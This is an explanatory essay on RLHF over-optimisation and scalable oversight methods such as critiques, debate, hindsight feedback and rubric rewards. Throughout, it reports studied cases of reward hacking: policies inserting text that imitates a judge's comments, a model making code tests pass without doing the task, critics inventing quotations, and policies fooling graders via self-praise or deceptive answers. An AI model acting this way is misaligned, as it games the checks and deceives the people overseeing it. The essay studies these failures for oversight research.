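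In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" and says that RLHF "can never fully solve" it, because the reward comes from a learned model rather than a function that fully describes the task. He lists several ways to reduce the problem, including ensembles and larger policies, although Gao and colleagues found that larger policies over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones.

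Part of the dispute is about what counts as RLHF. The identifiability argument implies that removing unknown judging errors requires something besides comparisons, such as an assumption about people or an independent check. If a contractor runs a proof checker before she chooses, a developer could call this RLHF with better feedback or a different method. Lambert's claim about over-optimisation does not depend on the label, because it concerns modelling error, which would remain even if every contractor judged perfectly.

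## Can people be helped to judge better?

A contractor with a proof checker can reject a smooth but faulty proof without spotting the error herself. Most answers have no such checker, so researchers look for other ways to help people judge, usually with AI models. They call this work scalable oversight because they want the help to keep pace as models improve. If people choose the better answer more often, R-human moves closer to R*, and developers can keep training reward models as before.

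### Measuring whether the help works

To find out whether help improves judgement, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the judges don't. In a design called sandwiching, the judges know less than the experts who supply the standard, and the result is the share of the gap that the help closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy with help} - \text{accuracy without help}}{\text{accuracy of the standard} - \text{accuracy without help}}$$

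Help for non-experts can be measured by how much of the gap between them and experts it closes. For example, if non-experts are right 50% of the time alone and 70% with help, and experts are right 90% of the time, the help closes half the gap. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant before answering difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

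Researchers can also create the gap by hiding a text from the judge, or by using a small AI model to judge a larger one. These designs test different things, because a judge who hasn't seen a story mainly needs someone to quote it, while a judge who has read a proof and can't follow it needs help understanding it.

All these tests stop working once nobody can supply the standard. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a former OpenAI researcher suggested deliberately adding flaws to answers as a partial solution. Saunders and colleagues had already done this with summaries. The altered answer is almost certainly worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. However, it is difficult to make the planted flaws resemble the mistakes that models make by themselves.

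### Critiques

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic using code with planted bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program. The rankings were used to train a reward model, and PPO was used to train a GPT-4 model to write critiques that scored well. The critic was itself a product of RLHF, but the contractors judging its critiques knew where the bug was, which ordinary contractors don't.

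The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred AI-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor read the critique and, in 24% of these cases, found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is slightly biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

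The critic model reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. Contractors who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

Finding more bugs is useful for training only if people then make better decisions. The FAR.AI talk describes a test in which people had to say whether a program worked, without running it. They were right slightly more often with the critic's help, but the difference could have been due to chance. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted judgements, so their study does not show how much the policy would have improved.

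Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critique helps weaker AI models judge a stronger model's answers. The stronger model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer unopposed. The judges' score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised this score by about 7 to 16 percentage points, and in the other two it made no difference.

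In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without testing it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a test developers could run before relying on a critic.

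With help, judges in the successful pairs also accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting a wrong answer is the worse error for training because it reinforces that answer, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

The main objection to critiques is that the critic may share the policy's blind spots, especially if both are versions of the same model. Suppose contractors miss 40% of flaws and the critic misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 8% of flaws. If the critic misses only flaws that people also miss, both miss 20%, and training will favour answers with those flaws.

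A model can find some of its own mistakes because finding a fault is often easier than avoiding it. Some of Elasky and colleagues' critics were useful even though they were copies of the model that had written the answers. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant bugs that the current critic missed in at least one of three attempts, to focus training on its weaknesses. This method can address only the weaknesses that a person can find.

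A critic can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared AI graders' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same pairs of answers. When the grader chose the better answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the human critiques were the standard, some of the critiques counted as flawed may have identified real faults that people overlooked. The errors that remain after a critique are those that both the person and the critic miss, plus any false alarms that the person believes.

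### The case for debate

A critic's false alarm does less harm if someone can answer it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI models. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

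"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge follows one line of argument to a point she can check, without seeing a full comparison of the two places. Each debater has a reason to choose the line most damaging to the other.

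Counting primes shows how much work this can save the judge. Alice states how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers, and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some subtraction and one primality test instead of a million, and Alice could not have lied about the total without being caught.

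Irving and colleagues expressed this in the language of complexity theory. If H is a check that the judge can do quickly, a debate with one statement from each side settles questions of the form

$$\exists x\; \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that Alice can make a statement x that stands up to every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With enough turns, perfect debaters can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only problems whose answers she can check directly.

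The theorem assumes debaters who always make the best move and a judge who is always right about the last step. In the paper's one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could support their claims only by revealing real pixels, so the experiment did not test how well a judge handles false or misleadingly worded arguments.

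### Debates in words

Early tests of debate in natural language gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier one- and two-turn debates about short stories had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Longer debates did better when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the same setting, debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

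Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen side, but this is a weak comparison because half the consultants were defending a wrong answer with nobody to contradict them. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't see.

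Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without hiding a text from them. The 507 participants were asked about little-known technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, on which roughly half of them started with a false belief. They picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who could be assigned to either side, final accuracy was about 50%.

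The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but with roughly 90 people in this condition, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not help.

AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. This would fit an earlier suggestion by Irving and Askell, cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

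### When the lie is more persuasive

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) pointed out that misleading arguments could let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far rhetoric can move a verdict. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case, without changing the facts of the story. Among 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

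The tricks helped whichever side used them, so they made verdicts depend less on the truth without favouring falsehood. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so these rewrites are probably stronger than ordinary rhetoric. The researchers also rewrote only one side of each debate, whereas two trained debaters would both learn the tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out.

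Debate can also remain useful when judges are sometimes fooled, as long as they know when they are unsure. Carro and colleagues found that 61% of all verdicts after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of verdicts from judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could train on the confident verdicts alone, but would have to discard nearly three-quarters of the data.

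In a debate, some false arguments are too hard for either the judge or the opposing debater to refute. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose without prompting in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false part. He gives each part a probability of being true, and Alice must name a probability that is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give many parts a low probability, and she can't show that any of his numbers is wrong.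 They proved that Bob can do this with about as much computation as Alice uses.

The new rules also defeat some honest arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the argument is 90% likely to hold, but at 99% per step it is only 37% likely. Bob can defeat such an argument with doubts too small for Alice to refute. The proof therefore guarantees success for honest provers only if their argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts barely affect the conclusion. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, but the researchers have since corrected it.

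A debate can do harm even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that many sets of true statements can win the same argument. A debater can choose among them for other purposes, such as giving the judge a particular impression of something she was not asked about. Holland and colleagues prove that small hints of this kind can add up over many rounds without making the debater lose.

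### Training with an opponent

The tests described so far measure verdicts on fixed models, but over-optimisation appears only in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite standing in for a human judge. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

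Without a critic, accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert text that imitated the judge's own comments, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that peak. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training without a critic. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

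This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them, although letting the solver reply partly offset this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues also found higher accuracy, but its critics learned to win with spurious objections.

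Both experiments used mathematics and AI judges. Persuasion may be harder to tell apart from sound argument with human judges and with questions that have no clear-cut answer. The errors that remain after debate come from the judge's false beliefs about the final point in dispute and from flaws that neither debater can find.

### Dividing the work

Models can narrow a question by cooperating as well as by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers reduced their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge could check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

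Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to supervision as a whole. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a process in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, so that each generation of reward models helps to train a more capable one. Suppose people cannot judge a long report on a new medicine, but can judge a model that checks its statistics and another that summarises the trials it cites. Developers train both models with ordinary RLHF, people use them to judge reports, and a reward model learns from those judgements. The report-writing model trained with that reward model can then help people judge something harder, such as a plan for a whole research programme.

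The method assumes that checking work is easier than doing it at every level, including for the helpers' work. It also assumes that mistakes don't build up. If a judge is right about each part of a 20-part report 98% of the time, and her errors are independent, she is right about all 20 parts only 67% of the time. An error in the first generation of helpers can also affect every later one.

There is less evidence for the full procedure than for its first step. McAleese and colleagues call critiques the first step, and say they do not know when a second would be worthwhile or whether critiques would work for it. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate and the detection of hidden flaws in code. Oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

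Some tasks can't be judged just by checking their parts. The man with the café plan could have every figure checked and find each one correct, because the problem was that the plan left out rent. A helper can also look for omissions, and an opponent in a debate has a reason to point them out. But someone still has to know what a complete plan would contain and judge how the parts fit together, so dividing the work still leaves error in those judgments.

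Developers can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. The FAR.AI talk describes an experiment with school mathematics in which one model wrote correct solutions, another wrote convincing wrong ones, and a small model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's work. When a model was trained only for correct answers, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. But the first model solved fewer problems than it might have, perhaps because it had to do all its reasoning in the text that the small model checked.

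### Judging after the consequences

People who rate advice before acting on it have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. If praise for a man's plan to open a café makes him expect success, he rates the praise highly. Asking him to rate it after the café has opened removes the advantage that praise gains from this expectation.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feedback given in foresight from feedback given in hindsight. Foresight feedback weights each possible outcome by how likely the user thinks it is after reading the answer, much as in Lang and colleagues' formula for judges who see only part of what happened. Hindsight feedback uses the outcome itself, or a simulation of it. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, which the buyer needs. The purchase is worth 1 if the claim is true and −1 if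 false. A buyer who is 90% sure of the claim expects 0.8 but gets −1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the buyer more confident, but this doesn't change the hindsight value, which depends on the television's actual resolution.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A chatbot advised a simulated shopper who could not see the products' features. The shopper chose, a language model generated the outcome, and the shopper rated the advice only after that. They collected 10,000 such comparisons for training, all from an AI judge, and trained other chatbots on ratings given before the outcome was known. With these immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell below zero.

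Two hundred people then shopped with one of two versions of the chatbot and rated it before and after learning whether the product met their needs. The scale for real value runs from −1, for a product that fails to meet the need, to 1, for the cheapest one that does.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
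| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally at first, so an ordinary comparison would have shown no difference between the one that helped them and the one that usually led to regret.

Hindsight feedback is limited because many outcomes come too late or never become visible. A café may take two years to fail, and a man who was talked out of a good plan never learns what he missed. In the study, too, people who bought nothing received no further information. Simulating outcomes removes the wait, but the feedback then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of events, but they argue that the simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no reason to lie, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot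 says. The chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. The errors that remain after hindsight feedback come from consequences that the simulator gets wrong or that people overlook even when shown them.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

If help no longer makes people's judgments good enough, developers might hope that a capable model will learn what people meant instead of copying their mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, using a small model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model on those imperfect labels and compared it with the small model and with a large model trained on correct labels. If the larger model outperforms the small model that labelled its training data, this is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

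This could work because a teacher's random mistakes, like those of individual contractors, tend to cancel out, but systematic mistakes do not, and a more capable student may learn them more exactly.

According to the FAR.AI talk, larger student models beat their teachers on a range of language tasks, and the advantage grew with the student's size. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two answers people prefer, the improvement was small and hardly grew with size. The speaker took this as some evidence that RLHF will not keep working once people become the weak teachers. He also warned that people may make different mistakes from small language models.

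Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' later experiment is consistent with both the hope and the worry. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems by itself, so the policy trained on its verdicts without a critic overtook the judge before it began to exploit the judge's errors.

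## Can preferences be replaced by a better signal?

Critiques, debate and hindsight all help a judge decide which answer is better. For some tasks, developers can replace the judge with an automatic check. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it works. Developers can then train the model to pass that check instead of training it to maximise a predicted preference.

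In an August 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", because it gives high scores to the kinds of answer that raters tend to like, while the actual objective is to solve problems correctly. He added that nobody had convincingly trained a language model on actual rewards in an open domain at scale. Such rewards are hard to define for most tasks, and his examples included summarising an article, telling a joke and rewriting a Java program in Python. The Java rewrite is the easiest of these to score, since a developer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

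### Checks that a program can run

A verifiable reward is usually 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

Here m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

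When true quality is correctness and the check is sound, R-train equals R*, so there is no judging or modelling error, and a confident tone does not raise the reward. The check also stays accurate as the policy's writing changes, so developers can train for much longer than with a reward model without collecting fresh labels.

Another advantage of mathematics is that a correct answer is good evidence of valid reasoning, because the answer is hard to guess when there are many possibilities. Wang and colleagues, who compared AI graders' critiques with human ones, also examined solutions to maths problems and found that models very rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

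In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spoke to three researchers about AI systems that speed up AI research. According to a Chinese news report by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, one of them, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, offered an explanation of why reinforcement learning had worked better than most people expected. He said imitation makes a model match every word of an example, including many that don't matter, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. But he gave much of the credit to earlier training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning, which he said had already taken models about 80% of the way.

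Models improved quickly at mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that they could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

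A check of the final answer doesn't assess the rest of the response. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that this leaves out the quality of the reasoning, and describes work that added penalties for spurious steps in mathematical solutions. A proof checker examines every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

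Tests of code leave more room for error. Suppose a developer wants a function that converts dates and writes ten tests for it. A program that stores the ten expected outputs passes them all. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model that had learned during training to make programming tests pass without doing the tasks. They could detect this by reading the model's written reasoning, where the plan was often explicit. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a much smaller case, in which the reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

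The size of this gap depends on the tests, and choosing them takes human judgement. Wen and colleagues' policy, for example, became better at fooling people when only the two easiest tests counted. The effect was much smaller, if there was one at all, when every test counted.

Automated checks can also produce better preference data. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lower case. A developer prompts a model once with the rule and once without it, and a program confirms which answer follows the rule. The comparison needs no human label, and in narrow areas like this one, such pairs can work better than pairs chosen for overall quality. But the program checks only for lower case, so a dull paragraph that follows the rule would rank above a beautiful one with a single capital letter.

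### Turning an expert's standards into a checklist

Most questions have no single answer that a program can look up. A rubric divides quality into smaller questions, such as whether a medical answer gives a safe dose, and an AI grader answers each with yes or no. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the answers as a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

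Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the known solution, this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

Gunjal and colleagues had an AI model read a question with a reference answer and write 7 to 20 grading criteria. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

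Suppose answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 units, while answer B recommends 150 units with a warning but shows no calculation. In slightly shortened form, the rubric treats them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
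| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidity is severe and calls for care | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

A strict grader gives A 2.0 of the 5.3 available points, or 0.38, and gives B 2.6 points, or 0.49. A grader who accepts half of the fourth criterion raises A to 0.51, so the dangerous answer scores higher. Fixed weights can make the ranking this sensitive to a single judgment. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10.

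They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
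| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by almost eight points, and turning it into a rubric added about four more. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the grader what a good answer contains. An AI model can write the rubric about as well as a person can if someone supplies a good answer first. A generic rubric worked less well than rubrics written for each question.

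In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both provided the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that grader scores highly. A multiple-choice science test largely avoids this problem. The best rubric method's relative improvement over a plain overall score was 7% on that test, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

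### Over-optimising a rubric

Two later studies again used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, but measured the results with stronger models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that all three panel models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The policy was increasingly learning to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes.

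Many of those mistakes resembled the lenient grading of answer A. In about a third of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In others, it credited a claim the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that mentioned the right topic but not the right fact. A stronger training grader made about one-seventh as many mistakes, with nearly the same mix of types, and its error rate did not rise during training.

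Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training with the stronger grader on medical questions. Given the rubric, the panel models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were about one point more complete, but nearly three points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct.

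The content of the rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain more easily than the ways it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty, since removing the pitfall criteria from their AI-written rubrics did not change the HealthBench score.

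The panel is not a perfect measure of quality either. Its members agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but nobody checked its overall preferences against people's in the same way. The three AI models could share a bias against long answers that a patient would find useful. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to such a bias, and the trained policy's answers did contain more incorrect claims.

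In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had seen with reward models. On medical questions from a different source than the training data, the score given by a stronger grader peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Greater strictness would lower the stronger grader's scores throughout, so it cannot explain why the two graders' scores moved in opposite directions.

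As a remedy, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at every step. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary then no longer always earns a point for good organisation. If three criteria reward much the same thing, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so the team also tried dropping similar criteria together. On science questions, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The peak score hardly changed, and the score still fell 16 points from that peak, so the method slows over-optimisation but does not prevent it.

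Other repairs change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects before training starts, while *CARE* (2026) rewrites flawed criteria and adds new ones during training. *CARE* compares this to collecting fresh human labels in RLHF. Both are limited because a person or another model has to recognise that a high-scoring answer is bad.

Some exploits are as crude as an answer asserting its own correctness. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined answers that earned points this way. When the researchers told the grader to quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

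### Written principles and the grader's own biases

Rubrics for each question grew out of constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022 that used one set of written principles for every question. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and learned to imitate the revisions. An AI grader then compared pairs of new answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and a reward model learned from those choices. In the original version, the AI grader compared answers only for harmlessness, and people still compared them for helpfulness.

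Both Anthropic and OpenAI still train on stated principles. Anthropic published a longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Lambert objects that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received, and calls the link from data to behaviour "largely unaudited".

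Using written principles moves some human judgement to an earlier stage, where people can debate it openly. Someone has to write the principles and decide which takes priority when honesty and kindness conflict. The grader then has to apply them, and a grader that treats a confident tone as a sign of truth will choose a confident falsehood even when told to pick the more honest answer.

AI graders are biased towards long answers, flattery and self-praise, according to Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To test how such biases affect training, they added a half-point bonus for a chosen feature to a grader's score and tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. After training with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1%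 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without the bonus.

The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for particular words after 116 steps, but took 478 steps to begin exploiting one for self-praise, which at first appeared more often in bad answers. The preferences that people and graders share, such as a preference for detail, often favour features that already tend to appear in good answers, since detailed answers are often better.

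It is less clear whether graders get their biases from people. They may have inherited some, because most graders are assistants that companies have trained partly on human preferences. But inheritance can't be the whole explanation, since the commercial AI models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery much more than people did. Training may have exaggerated a weak human preference, or the bias may have come from elsewhere, such as the example answers that models imitate. Researchers could test this by training two graders that differ only in whether they learned from human preferences.

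Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its judgments with people's. This works well if those people are experts who check the facts, but if they are hurried contractors, the grader that makes the same mistakes will look the most accurate.

### Graders that reason before they score

An ordinary reward model outputs a score immediately. A reasoning reward model first writes out an assessment, so it can repeat a calculation or notice a contradiction. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this provides a better training signal. They treated the verdicts of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller graders to predict them, some with reasoning and some without.

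Before this training, reasoning improved agreement with the gold standard for every size of grader except the smallest. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, but policies trained with the non-reasoning graders soon showed the familiar rise in reward and fall in gold score. Policies trained with the reasoning graders earned very high gold scores, even when the reasoning grader had 4 billion parameters and the non-reasoning one had 14 billion.

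The experiment would have seemed a clear success if the researchers had not read the answers. The successful policies had learned a kind of response that failed to do the task but deceived the graders, including the gold standard. It also deceived GPT-4.1, the grader for a popular benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the graders' instructions to discourage such answers.

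Reasoning also leaves the target unchanged. Developers usually train these graders with a reward of 1 when their verdict matches a human preference label. This reward is verifiable, but the verdict is checked against R-human. If the label favours a confident falsehood, the grader learns to argue for choosing it.

The reward also teaches little about sound reasoning, because a grader with two options can guess correctly half the time. This helps explain the flawed critiques that Wang and colleagues found behind many correct verdicts. They got better graders by adding a reward for making the same main points as a human-written critique. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a critique was sound, it was right about 73% of the time, but comparing the critique with a human one raised this to 92%. The test used only 49 critiques, so these figures are rough. Human critiques are expensive, and the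 team trained another model to predict how well a new critique would match one.

### Will progress on checkable tasks spread?

If training on mathematics and code also made models better at giving advice or choosing research topics, developers would have less need for a reward in those areas. Researchers disagree about how much this happens.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but when they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

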